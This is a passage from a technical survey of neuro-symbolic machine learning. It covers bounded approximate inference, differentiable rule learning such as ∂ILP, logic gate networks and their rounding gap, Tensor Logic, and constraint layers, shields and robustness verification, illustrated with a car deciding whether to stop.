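I-MLE scored nearly as well on large maps as on small ones in the route-planning tests by Seibt and colleagues. On 12×12 maps it scored 95.3%, behind A-NeSI at 99.0%. On 30×30 maps it scored 93.4% with little variation, while A-NeSI averaged 67.6% and varied by 37 points between runs. Training on the larger maps took A-NeSI more than 26 hours and I-MLE less than four. But I-MLE needs a solver that finds the best solution quickly. Seibt and colleagues did not run it on Visual Sudoku because finding the most probable valid board for every training image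 would have taken too much computation.

### Approximations with certified bounds

An interrupted search can still provide a guarantee if it keeps track of what it has not examined. ApproxDPNL, the approximate version of DPNL, does this with a lower and an upper bound on the exact probability. In the driving example, both start at their extremes, 0 and 1:

1. With a pedestrian (0.4), the car certainly stops, so the lower bound rises to 0.4.
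2. With no pedestrian and no red light (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), it certainly goes, so the upper bound falls to 0.82.
3. The remaining cases, a red light without a pedestrian, have a total probability of 0.42. If the search stops here, the midpoint of 0.61 is off by at most 0.21.
4. If the search continues by checking for an emergency, both bounds reach 0.736.

Valentin and colleagues found that this shortcut reduced accuracy only slightly. On four-digit addition, a time-limited version reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the full search, and cut reasoning time from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds per example. On 9×9 Sudoku, where the full search timed out, the time-limited version classified 75.7% of boards correctly, compared with 72.3% for A-NeSI. Both started from a pretrained digit network.

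A valid bound can be too loose for a model to learn from. On 4×4 Sudoku with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, accuracy was 53.4%, close to guessing. It rose to 81.5% at 0.07 seconds and 88.0% at 0.08. The width of the interval shows how uncertain the probability is, but the researchers still had to find a useful time limit by experiment.

Verreet and colleagues' method, EXAL, uses sampling to bound the probability of a label. It draws assignments that explain the label, weights each by the network's probability, and trains the network on the weighted set. The total probability of the explanations found for "stop" is a lower bound on the probability of "stop", and 1 minus the total for "go" is an upper bound. By their own theorem, the estimate never exceeds the true probability and falls short until the program has found every explanation with a nonzero probability, although they call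 their training objective unbiased.

Bounding a probability does not bound its gradient. If the search above stops after the third step, neither 0.4 nor 0.82 depends on the emergency, so the derivative of their midpoint with respect to that concept is 0 instead of −0.42. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, 2025) shows that gradients from a subset of the satisfying assignments can be very far from the true ones. The researchers' framework, LUBAC, compiles two partial circuits. One represents the satisfying assignments found so far, and the other uses the non-satisfying ones to bound the probability from above, as AIhub's article of the same name (2026) explains. The researchers prove that the pair yields gradients within a bounded distance of the exact ones. In their experiments, networks trained this way generalized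 at least as well as networks trained with complete circuits, even with less than 150 seconds of compilation.

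## Training with soft rules and running exact ones

A system needs gradients only during training, so a designer can afterward discard the soft arithmetic and run ordinary true-or-false rules. Gradient descent can also choose the rules by adjusting each candidate's weight. The risky step is converting every weight to a definite yes or no at the end of training.

### Learning a program from examples

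Inductive logic programming finds rules from examples. A programmer supplies facts, statements that the rules should prove, and statements that they should not prove. For a program that learns what an even number is, the programmer might supply facts about which number is zero and which number follows each number. The rules should prove that 0, 2 and 4 are even, but not 1, 3 or 5. One solution is that zero is even and that any number two above an even number is even. "Two above" isn't among the facts, so the learner has to invent and define that relation.

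Classical systems look for rules that fit every example, so a single wrong label can put the intended program out of reach. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, replaced this search with gradient descent. Their method, differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), works as follows:

1. The programmer writes a template, which fixes how many relations the system may invent and how complex each rule may be. The program lists every rule that fits. Each rule has two conditions, and each relation has at most two rules.
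2. Every possible pair of rules for a relation gets a weight. A softmax function turns these weights into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The program reasons forward from the facts, which start at 1 while every other statement starts at 0. At each step it applies all the pairs at once. It multiplies the values of a rule's two conditions, keeps the highest value if there are several ways to derive a statement, and averages the results of the pairs by their probabilities. It then merges this new value b with the statement's old value a, using a + b − ab.
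4. After a fixed number of steps, the program compares the values with the labels, and back-propagation adjusts the weights.
5. When training ends, the program keeps every rule with a probability above 0.1. These rules form an ordinary logic program.

Suppose the system already has the relation "two above" and is choosing between two definitions of "even". Zero is even under both. Under the first definition, which has a probability of 0.8, any number two above an even number is also even. Under the second, which has a probability of 0.2, any number one above an even number is also even. After two inference steps, "2 is even" has a value of 0.8 and "1 is even" has a value of 0.2. Because 1 is labeled as not even, the gradient shifts weight to the first definition, which is correct.

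If training stopped at this point, the soft and discrete versions would give different results. Each further step derives "1 is even" again from the same rule, and the merging formula counts each repetition as new evidence. The value rises to 0.36, then 0.49, then 0.59, so the soft program would eventually classify 1 as even. Extraction would also go wrong, because both definitions are above the 0.1 threshold and together they prove that every number is even. Keeping only the more probable definition would give the right program.

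These discrepancies disappear if one pair of rules gets all the probability, because soft reasoning from true-or-false facts then gives the same values as ordinary derivation over the same number of steps. Evans and Grefenstette report that one pair did get all the probability on tasks with error-free data, unless training got stuck.

### Wrong labels, larger numbers and memory

∂ILP solved all 20 small tasks in the paper, which covered arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. Metagol, a classical system, solved 17 and went into an infinite loop on the other three. However, ∂ILP's success depended on its random starting weights, and many runs failed. Over 200 runs, it learned to recognize multiples of three 10% of the time and multiples of five 14% of the time. Evans and Grefenstette recommend running it many times and keeping the run that fits the training data best.

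To learn multiples of three, the system trained on the integers from 0 to 6 and was tested on 7, 8 and 9. In one solution, zero qualifies, and so does any number three above a qualifying number. Evans and Grefenstette conclude that this program works on integers of any size. This is an argument from the rules, not a measurement, but it is a good one because starting at zero and adding three reaches every multiple of three and nothing else. The soft model does not work on integers of any size, because it stops after a fixed number of steps.

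To test tolerance of wrong labels, the researchers swapped a fixed share of the positive and negative examples in six tasks. With 5% of the labels wrong, the mean squared test error was zero on all six. With 10% wrong, it was still zero on four tasks, and 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. At 20%, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. These are the soft model's errors, and they don't measure how often the extracted program was right.

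The main practical limit is memory. If each of a relation's two rules has 100 candidates, the relation needs 10,000 weights, one for every pair. Weighting each rule's candidates separately would take only 200, but this version got stuck on harder tasks, so the researchers kept the pairs. To save memory, they restricted statements to at most two arguments (which rules out "X gave Y to Z") and left out the larger standard datasets.

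### Programs that are right only as soft logic

In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022) checked extracted programs and found many "fuzzy solutions", programs that predict correctly under soft evaluation but incorrectly when their highest-weighted parts run as ordinary logic. The table shows how often the original ∂ILP method gave correct results on new data in their tests.

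| Task | Correct as soft logic | Correct as ordinary logic |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes share an edge, in either direction | 100% | 19% |
| Two nodes are connected by a path | 100% | 24% |
| A node is next to a red node | 90% | 46% |
| A node has two children | 100% | 61% |
| A number is even | 94% | 70% |

Evans and Grefenstette also reported 100% success on the first two tasks, using the soft measure. Purgał and colleagues used the same general template throughout, but Evans and Grefenstette wrote a narrow one for each task, which may have made their extracted programs right more often. When learning to compute the length of a list, ∂ILP succeeded in 92.5% of runs with the tailored template and in none with the general one. So part of what the system appears to learn comes from the person who wrote the template.

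Purgał and colleagues' own version puts weights on single conditions instead of pairs of rules, which saves enough memory for the system to invent up to 150 relations. It learned a correct program in ordinary logic for the shared-edge task in 94% of runs and for divisibility by five in 61%. The original method exceeded 46 gigabytes of memory on the divisibility task. But the new version introduced another kind of failure, in which an exact program fits the training data but gives wrong answers on new data. On the path task, 98% of the extracted programs were correct on the training data, but only 40% were correct on new data.

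### Measuring the loss in networks of logic gates

Logic gate networks make it easier to measure how much rounding reduces accuracy, because researchers can compare the soft and discrete versions on the same images. Each node takes two values from the previous layer and applies a gate such as "and". Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 possible gates. During training, a node computes all 16 with product formulas and averages the results using learned weights. After training, it keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

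The finished network is a circuit that runs very fast on simple hardware. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 61 million gates. They described the loss from rounding as minimal.

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows why rounding can pick the wrong gate. For example, a node might give a weight of 0.4 to the gate that outputs A, 0.3 to the gate that outputs B, and 0.3 to "A or B".

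| A | B | Soft output | Gate "A" | Gate "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft outputs are closest to "A or B", with squared differences that add up to 0.25, compared with 0.45 for "A". Rounding still picks "A" because it has the largest single weight. Suppose A stood for a red light, B for a pedestrian, and the output for whether a car should stop. With a pedestrian in the road and no red light, the soft node's output would lean toward stopping, while the rounded node's output would be to drive on.

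The problem is that the 16 gates overlap, so several can support the same output while splitting the weight. Rüttgers and colleagues instead learn the four outputs directly and round each at 0.5, which gives "A or B" in this example. This also cuts the number of weights per node from 16 to 4. On a 100-class version of the photograph task, in a convolutional network with five times the usual depth, the two schemes were only a few percent apart before rounding, but the new one was more than 1.3 times as accurate after it.

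The discretization gap is the change in performance caused by this conversion. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured an accuracy loss of about 3% on CIFAR-10. Almost half the gates had not converged to a single logic function by the end of training. The gap was small on easier datasets, such as handwritten digits, and widened as networks got deeper.

Their remedy makes training more like later use. On each forward pass, the program adds random Gumbel noise to the 16 gate scores and runs only the gate with the highest total. It takes the gradient from the soft mixture, as the straight-through estimator does. The network therefore has to work with single gates from the start, and the noise favors weights that still work after small changes. This method shrank the gap by 98% and left no unsettled gates. Noise without the straight-through step also reduced the gap,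 but by less.

### Why confident gates are not enough

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that rounding isn't necessarily safe when every gate is nearly certain, even if the soft network is the best possible one.

The proof uses a network that adds up the outputs of many gates. Suppose the ideal output is 0.64 and the network has 1,000 gates, each adding 0.064 if it outputs 1. Every gate has a probability of 0.99 for "always 0" and 0.01 for "always 1". The soft sum is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.064 = 0.64, which matches the ideal output. Rounding sets every gate to 0, so the output becomes 0. Setting exactly ten gates to 1 would also give 0.64, but rounding each gate separately cannot produce that network. With a million gates, the error would be the same even if each gate were 99.999% certain.

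The construction is artificial and needs ever more gates as the certainty rises. It rules out a general guarantee but does not show that trained networks often behave this way. Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10 give better evidence about trained networks. How undecided a gate was only weakly predicted how much fixing it would change the loss, with average rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and network. In one small network, rounding every gate partway through training and then continuing gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% when rounding came only at the end.

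Gerlach also distinguishes the discretization gap from the "discrete optimality gap", the distance between the rounded network and the best discrete network. A model whose soft and rounded versions are equally bad has no discretization gap. Yousefi and colleagues' 98% reduction is therefore evidence that the rounded network matches the trained one, but a better discrete network could still exist.

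The choice of formulas also matters, because with Gödel logic, rounding before or after the calculation gives the same answer, except for ties at exactly 0.5. Its "or", the maximum of two numbers, is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is, and its "and", the minimum, exactly when both are. A system could use this to learn rules by treating "this rule is in use" as one more condition. Suppose R1, the rule to stop at a red light unless there is an emergency, is in use to degree 0.6 and its conditions hold to degree 0.7. The Gödel value is 0.6, so the car stops, as it would if both numbers were first rounded to 1. Product logic gives 0.42, so the soft system would go and the rounded one would stop. A system loses this advantage if it averages its candidates, as ∂ILP and logic gate networks do.

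### Tensor Logic and the temperature of zero

Tensor Logic, a language proposed by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, needs no separate program at the end. According to Rocha and colleagues, its central idea is that a logical rule is nearly the same thing as a multiplication of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

In a family of three, Abe is Homer's parent and Homer is Bart's. The "parent" table has a row and a column for each person, with a 1 for these two pairs and 0 everywhere else. The rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To check whether Abe is Bart's grandparent, the program multiplies the entry for "Abe is a parent of Y" by the entry for "Y is a parent of Bart" for each person Y, then adds the results. Only Homer gives a nonzero product, so the sum is 1. A step function turns any positive sum into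 1, because a conclusion is no more true when it can be reached in two ways.

This calculation gives the same answers as Datalog, a language of if-then rules about a finite set of named things. Rocha and colleagues also require that every variable in a rule's conclusion appear in its conditions and that the tables cover every entity in use.

The language can also represent each person by a learned vector, with a temperature setting that controls how much the similarity between vectors affects the reasoning. At temperature zero, each person matches only themselves and the reasoning is purely deductive. Above zero, facts about one entity also apply in part to similar entities, as in neural theorem provers, and conclusions no longer follow from the rules alone. If the vectors for Lisa and Maggie match to degree 0.6, looking up Maggie also returns 0.6 times the table's values for Lisa. A programmer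 can set the temperature separately for each rule, keeping some strict and letting others work by analogy.

Even at zero, the tables have a fixed size. Adding a new baby to the family requires a new row and column, whereas an extracted rule applies to the baby as soon as someone states who the parents are. A fixed table also cannot hold terms that grow without limit, such as "the successor of the successor of" and so on, which the fuller logic language Prolog allows.

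### What has to be exact when the system is used

∂ILP and Tensor Logic both use a lot of soft arithmetic, yet both can end in exact deduction. A criterion from Rocha and colleagues explains why: a system generalizes beyond its training data only if the computation it uses after training has the same structure as the process that produced the data. An approximation fitted to examples doesn't meet this criterion, however accurate it is on those examples. The criterion doesn't restrict how the system finds the right structure, so training can use gradient descent, fuzzy logic or random search.

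| System | What produces the answer in use | Verdict under the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | Fitted networks, combined by fuzzy formulas | Fails |
| ∂ILP | The extracted program | Passes |
| Tensor Logic at temperature zero | Tables of 0 and 1 | Passes for the entities in the tables |
| Tensor Logic above zero | Similarity between learned vectors | Fails |
| DeepProbLog | An exact count over a network's probabilities | The count passes, but the probabilities are fitted |

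For systems with several parts, Rocha and colleagues propose an inference-path rule, under which a result inherits the limits of every fitted component it passes through and no others. In the driving example, the network's reading of the red light is on the path to "stop", so the decision can be no more reliable than that reading allows. If the car took its emergency status from the siren switch, that input would pass through no fitted component. A network that only suggested candidate rules during development would be off the path.

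In their experiments with images, Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to a trained digit classifier and had it learn to tell whether the number in one image was less than the number in another. The classifier was right 98% of the time and each answer needed two readings, so even a perfect "less than" program could not be expected to do much better than 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. They therefore counted a run as successful if it reached 96%.

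Errors can also grow along the path. A fitted step, unlike an exact one, adds a small error that later steps may enlarge. If every step doubled the error, an initial error of 0.0001 would exceed 100 after twenty steps. This is a worst case, since many steps shrink errors instead.

### How well the criterion holds up

The support for the criterion is mostly argument, plus a few small demonstrations on mathematical functions. In one, the target depended only on a point's distance from the center, and the networks received only that distance, calculated exactly. Their error stayed near 0.05 at new angles but rose to 4.88 at new distances, where ordinary networks had an error of 2.42. This fits the inference-path rule, but the result for angles was guaranteed because the networks' input didn't include the angle.

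Another demonstration used the function sin(x² + y²), with training points at distances between 1 and 2.2 and test points up to 4. A search over formulas found the exact function and had almost no error on the distant points that the researchers scored. A standard network had an error of 2.33, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. But the search succeeded because a person had put sine on its list of allowed operations. When the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula without warning. Someone who checked would have seen the mistake in its poor fit to the training data. Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that existing systems are exact only where a designer supplied the right structure.

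It is also hard to say what would count against the criterion. For a counterexample, Rocha and colleagues require exact agreement that does not degrade on test cases chosen to break the system, so high accuracy on new entities is not enough. A fitted model fails that standard almost by definition, yet an engineer may accept a small error over the range that matters. The criterion is most useful for tasks where small errors build up or where inputs can lie far outside the training data.

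The verdict on ∂ILP also needs a qualification. Rocha and colleagues cite its success on integers of any size, but Evans and Grefenstette tested it only up to 9 and argued the general claim from the rules. The criterion as worded requires the extracted program to match the process behind the data, and many extracted programs don't. In Purgał and colleagues' tests, 81% of the original method's programs for the shared-edge task were wrong when run as ordinary logic. Running them exactly makes their errors consistent, which Rocha and colleagues count as an advantage because a person can inspect a wrong rule and trace the fault to training. That is realistic for a four-line program, but much less so for a circuit of 61 million gates.

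A system can also give correct answers without having learned the intended rule. In a further experiment, Evans and Grefenstette had ∂ILP learn both the rule for "the number before" and which number each digit image stood for. It learned to read every digit n as 9 − n, so an image of 0 counted as 9 and an image of 1 as 8, and it used "the number after" as its rule. The two reversals canceled out, so the answers were right.

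## Penalties, hard constraints and what each guarantees

Many systems let a neural network choose the output and use rules only to exclude outputs that are impossible or forbidden. A designer can apply such a rule during training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network's predictions conflict with it. The designer can instead make the rule a hard constraint by adding a component that makes every output comply when the system is used.

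### One rule applied both ways

Suppose a network assigns independent probabilities of 0.6 to "go" and 0.5 to "stop", and exactly one of them must hold. There are four possible combinations.

| Go | Stop | Network's probability | Allowed? | Probability after enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.30 | yes | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | yes | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| no | no | 0.20 | no | 0 |

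The semantic loss is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the total probability of the allowed combinations. Here the total is 0.5, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Since the total is a weighted model count, rewriting the rule in an equivalent form doesn't change the loss, whereas it can with fuzzy logic.

The derivative of the allowed total is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 with respect to "go" and 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 with respect to "stop". Training on this penalty alone therefore lowers "stop", even if the image shows a pedestrian. Once "stop" is below 0.5, training also raises "go". The rule only requires the network to choose between them, so the network has to learn the right choice from the labels.

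A low semantic loss on the training images does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the constraint on new images. It could assign 0.6 to both "go" and "stop" on a new image, and rounding would then select both actions.

A semantic probabilistic layer instead changes the output. It sets the probability of each forbidden combination to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which gives 0.6 for "go" and 0.4 for "stop". This works for any network, even an untrained one.

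### Semantic probabilistic layers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's distribution over outputs, c is 1 if an output satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability that q gives to outputs that satisfy the rules. Both q and c are circuits, and c is built by knowledge compilation. If the two circuits split the variables in compatible ways, computing the formula takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

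The distribution q can represent dependence between labels by mixing several distributions that each treat the labels as independent. For example, "go" might be nearly certain in one and "stop" in another. The formula also has exact gradients, so the network can train with the layer in place.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with a plain network and with the semantic loss on three tasks. In the first, the network had to find the shortest path through a 4×4 grid with missing connections. In the second, it had to predict a person's ranking of four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. In the third, it had to find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12×12 Warcraft map. Each cell of the table gives the share of outputs that were valid, then the share that exactly matched the correct answer.

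| Task | Plain network | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% / 5.6% | 75.2% / 28.5% | 100% / 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% / 1.0% | 69.8% / 15.0% | 100% / 20.8% |
| Warcraft route | 56.9% / 55.0% | 61.2% / 59.4% | 100% / 78.2% |

The plain Warcraft network labeled 97.7% of the map cells correctly, but 43% of its routes were invalid because a single wrong cell can break a route. The layer labeled slightly fewer cells correctly (96.3%), but enforcing the constraint improved compliance and produced many more correct routes. Still, more than a fifth of the layer's Warcraft routes and nearly four-fifths of its sushi rankings were valid but wrong.

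The layer and the usual form of the semantic loss both need a compiled circuit, so neither can handle the 9×9 Sudoku board.

### Projection layers

A projection layer moves a forbidden output to a nearby allowed one. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) does this for numerical outputs under rules that offer alternatives. In one example, the output must lie between 0 and 10. One rule requires it to be at most 3 or at least 6, and another requires it to be at most 4 or at least 7. Together they allow only 0 to 3 and 7 to 10. If the network predicts 4.5, the nearest allowed value is 3.

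Fast solvers for such problems need a region without gaps, but filling the gap between 3 and 7 would allow the prediction, 4.5. DisjunctiveNet avoids this by adding a second coordinate for the distance from the prediction. The best point in the lower interval is 3, at distance 1.5, and the best point in the upper interval is 7, at distance 2.5. The layer joins the two intervals into one shape and finds the point with the smallest distance coordinate. That coordinate increases along the edge from 3 to 7, so the solver returns 3.

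The proof of this guarantee requires a solver that returns a corner of the shape, as the standard simplex method does. If the network predicts 5, both 3 and 7 are at distance 2, and every point on the edge between them has the same cost. A solver that can stop anywhere on that edge could return 5, which breaks both rules.

Combining the rules before filling the gaps can also require a lot of computation, because the number of combinations can double with every active rule that has two alternatives. Treating each rule separately and then intersecting the results takes less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the output satisfies the rules. For a prediction of 4.5, it could return 5.5, which also breaks both rules.

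Pal and Li tested both versions on a simulated cooling system with seven rules, such as "in hot weather, run the chiller at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more". The full version satisfied every active rule, even in hotter and more humid conditions than in training, and had much smaller errors than the plain and penalty-trained networks. It took about 29 milliseconds per output and the faster version about 25, while a plain network took less than a thousandth of a millisecond. In a stress test with ten active rules, the full version took 920 milliseconds and the faster version 8.

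*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a faster projection layer for outputs chosen from a list. Suppose the rules require a shape to be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other two colors 0.5 and 0.2. The layer moves the 0.3 and the 0.5 close to their average, leaving yellow just ahead at 0.405 and the other color at 0.395. If there are several choices, the layer goes through them in a fixed order. A compilation step beforehand identifies which early choices would leave a later one with no allowed value.

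Processing labels in order is fast, but the result can be very unlikely under the network's predictions. If the network gives "go" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" 0.9, a layer that handles "go" first sets it to true and must then set "stop" to false. A semantic probabilistic layer, which also satisfies the rule, would give "stop" a probability of 0.86.

Konathala and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. Under this limit, CASPER was the only method that guaranteed valid routes on 30×30 Warcraft maps, though only 12.1% of its routes were optimal. A plain network produced valid routes 6.4% of the time. In a task of adding single digits, CASPER took 1.5 seconds per round of training with two digits, 5.9 seconds with 16 and 240 seconds with 1,024. A semantic probabilistic layer took 4.1 seconds with two digits and exceeded the limit with 16.

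The semantic probabilistic layer also exceeded the limit on the 12×12 maps, where Ahmed and colleagues had obtained 78.2%. Konathala and colleagues encoded each route as a step-by-step walk across the map, so the two results come from different encodings.

Their experiments on the 12×12 maps also separate the effect of enforcement from that of training. Adding CASPER to an already trained network made every route valid and raised the share of cheapest routes from 59.7% to 78.3%, close to the 78.7% reached by training with the layer. Training with the layer did not teach the network to comply without it. When the layer was removed after training, only 60.5% of routes were valid, slightly fewer than for a network that had never had the layer.

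### Shields and fallback solvers

A shield constrains an agent's actions much as these layers constrain a network's outputs. According to Marra and colleagues, it can check, restrict, repair or reject a proposed action, both in use and during training, where it can prevent dangerous trial and error. In the driving example, it would replace "go" with "stop" whenever the extractor detects a pedestrian, but it would allow "go" if the extractor missed the pedestrian.

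A shield may also have to look ahead, because at high speed "go" can be harmless now and still leave the car unable to stop before the next crossing. The shield then needs a model of how the car brakes and how pedestrians move, and its guarantee holds only if that model is right. Marra and colleagues note that looking further ahead can greatly increase the computation.

*Position* (2026) gives figures for a related design, in which a program checks each answer and calls a conventional solver if the check fails. A neural Sudoku solver takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, and checking its answer takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. The network solves 89.5% of the puzzles in a test set unlike its training data, so the slower solver handles the remaining 10.5%. Every final answer is correct, because a completed Sudoku that obeys the rules and keeps the given digits is the solution.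 Checking the driving rules R1 to R3 could not show that a decision is right, because a wrong decision can also satisfy them.

### How often detectors break traffic requirements

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured how often networks violate simple requirements when nothing enforces them. They added 243 requirements to a collection of 22 dashcam videos in which each marked object can have any combination of 41 labels. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green, and anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The requirements allow about 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations.

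For all six detectors in the study, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one requirement, whichever threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 was used to assign labels. The share reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9. A typical prediction broke about two requirements, and the more accurate detectors did not consistently break fewer.

Some of these violations are missing labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two requirements, that every object has a type and that everything except a traffic light has a location. A high threshold leaves out many labels, so the 99% does not mean that nearly every prediction contradicted itself. But all six detectors also labelled some traffic lights as both red and green.

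The researchers then trained the detectors with fuzzy-logic penalties for violating the requirements. This improved accuracy in most cases, but it never significantly reduced the share of predictions that violated the requirements. Correcting the outputs with a solver removed every violation and took about a millisecond at most.

When the solver corrected the output by changing as few labels as possible, every detector became slightly less accurate. If a detector reports red with high confidence and green with low confidence, deleting either label counts as one change, so the solver may delete the correct one. Accuracy never fell when the solver prioritized changing the labels that the detector usually gets wrong. The best detector combined this kind of correction with a penalty. It broke no requirement and scored 31.8 out of 100 on a standard detection measure, compared with 30.8 for the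 same detector without either.

### Verifying the network and the rules together

Even with a hard constraint, a tiny change in an image can switch the output from one allowed answer to another. Robustness verification proves that a result holds for every image within a stated distance of the original, which testing cannot do because there are too many such images to check.

Interval bound propagation, a common method, replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. If one input to a unit lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their sum lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The method passes these bounds forward layer by layer. The true values always lie within the bounds, but the bounds are often too wide. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for verifying neural networks, also supports bounds that are linear functions, which capture correlations that intervals miss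 and are usually tighter.

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) extend this method to systems that combine networks with probabilistic rules. Since a compiled circuit consists only of arithmetic operations, they attach it to the network and pass the bounds through both.

Suppose that for all slightly altered versions of an image, the red-light probability stays between 0.65 and 0.75, the pedestrian's between 0.35 and 0.45, and the emergency's between 0.15 and 0.25. The probability of "stop" is lowest, at 0.667, when the first two are at their minimum and the emergency is at its maximum. It is highest, at 0.801, at the opposite extremes. Passing the bounds through the circuit gives a wider range, 0.606 to 0.884, because each step takes the worst case separately and the calculation can use 0.15 for the emergency in one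 branch and 0.25 in the other. The lower bound of 0.606 is above 0.5, so the system provably favors "stop" for all these images.

Each end of the exact range occurs at some combination of the concepts' lower and upper bounds, but n concepts have 2ⁿ such combinations. Manginas and colleagues show that finding the exact range is NP-hard even with a compiled circuit, and harder still without one. In their tests on sums of five handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the faster method verified 76.7% of the sums, compared with 78.3% when a solver computed the exact range for the circuit. With changes of up to 0.01, the solver could not verify any sum of five digits within 72 hours, while the faster method handled sums of up to six digits.

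They also applied the method to 240×320-pixel frames from ROAD-R. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars in front, and another output whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required braking for either hazard. A frame counted as robust if the probability that the rules were satisfied provably stayed above 0.5. Each frame took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Frames verified as robust |
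|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, four times the largest change in the table. We can therefore conclude almost nothing from these results about glare, rain or a sticker on a sign. The 0% also doesn't mean that such changes would fool the system, because the bounds may be too loose to prove that they wouldn't. Manginas and colleagues expect training networks specifically for verification to greatly increase the range.

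### The guarantees in order

The table orders the guarantees by how much each one claims.

| Guarantee | Methods that provide it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Semantic loss and other penalties | – |
| The output satisfies the rules | Projection layers, semantic probabilistic layers, shields | The rules allow at least one output; a shield also needs correct perception and a correct model of its surroundings |
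| The probability is correct given the inputs | Exact counts, semantic probabilistic layers | A circuit small enough to build; the network's own distribution taken as given |
| The result holds throughout a stated range of inputs | Robustness verification | A separate proof for each input, and no change larger than the stated limit |

A stronger guarantee doesn't always include the weaker ones. CASPER's outputs satisfy the rules, but the adjusted value of 0.405 for yellow is not the probability that the shape is yellow. A driving system that gives its rules a probability of 0.6 across the whole range counts as robust, even though its actions may still break them.

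None of these guarantees ensures that the system is right about the world, because each takes what the network detects in the image as given. Robustness can even make a mistake more stable, so that the network mistakes a red jacket for a traffic light in every slightly altered version of the image. Labels expose such mistakes in a test set, but a car on the road has no labels to check against.

### When the rules are wrong

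A model's output must satisfy a hard constraint even when the constraint is wrong. Suppose an engineer writes the rule "stop at every red light" and forgets emergency vehicles. An ambulance's network may have learned from examples to give "go" a probability of 0.99 and "stop" 0.01 at a red light, but a semantic probabilistic layer that enforces the rule gives "stop" a probability of 1.

This disagreement is visible in the total before division, but not in the final probability. The only allowed combination, "stop" without "go", had a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. An engineer who recorded this total would see that the layer had selected a combination to which the network assigned almost no probability. Either the rule or the network could be wrong, so someone would have to look at the case.

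Contradictory rules are worse. Suppose one rule requires a car to stop at a red light, another requires it to go in an emergency, and a third requires it to do exactly one of the two. For an ambulance at a red light in an emergency, no output satisfies all three. In classical logic, a prover could then derive "stop", "go" and any other statement, because there is no situation in which the facts and rules all hold and the statement is false.

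When no output satisfies the rules, the semantic loss becomes infinite, the semantic probabilistic layer divides by zero, and a projection layer has no allowed point to move to. CASPER's compiler reports rules that can never be satisfied together. But if the layer can change the concepts "red light" and "emergency", the three rules can be satisfied whenever the two aren't both true. The compiler then reports no conflict, and in the ambulance case the layer sets either "emergency" or "red light" to false.

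Pal and Li classified blood cells by gene activity, using rules which said that if certain genes are active, at least one of the associated cell types must receive a high enough probability. For some cells, the active rules contradicted each other. The layer then passed on the network's answer unchanged. This avoids a breakdown but gives up the guarantee for those cells, so a user would need to know when it happens.

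Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every label in their dataset satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which people often ignore. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move toward and away from the car at once, because some labels wrongly marked an object as doing both. The remaining rules can therefore never conflict with a correct answer in the test, an advantage that rules for new roads would not have.

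### The case for penalties

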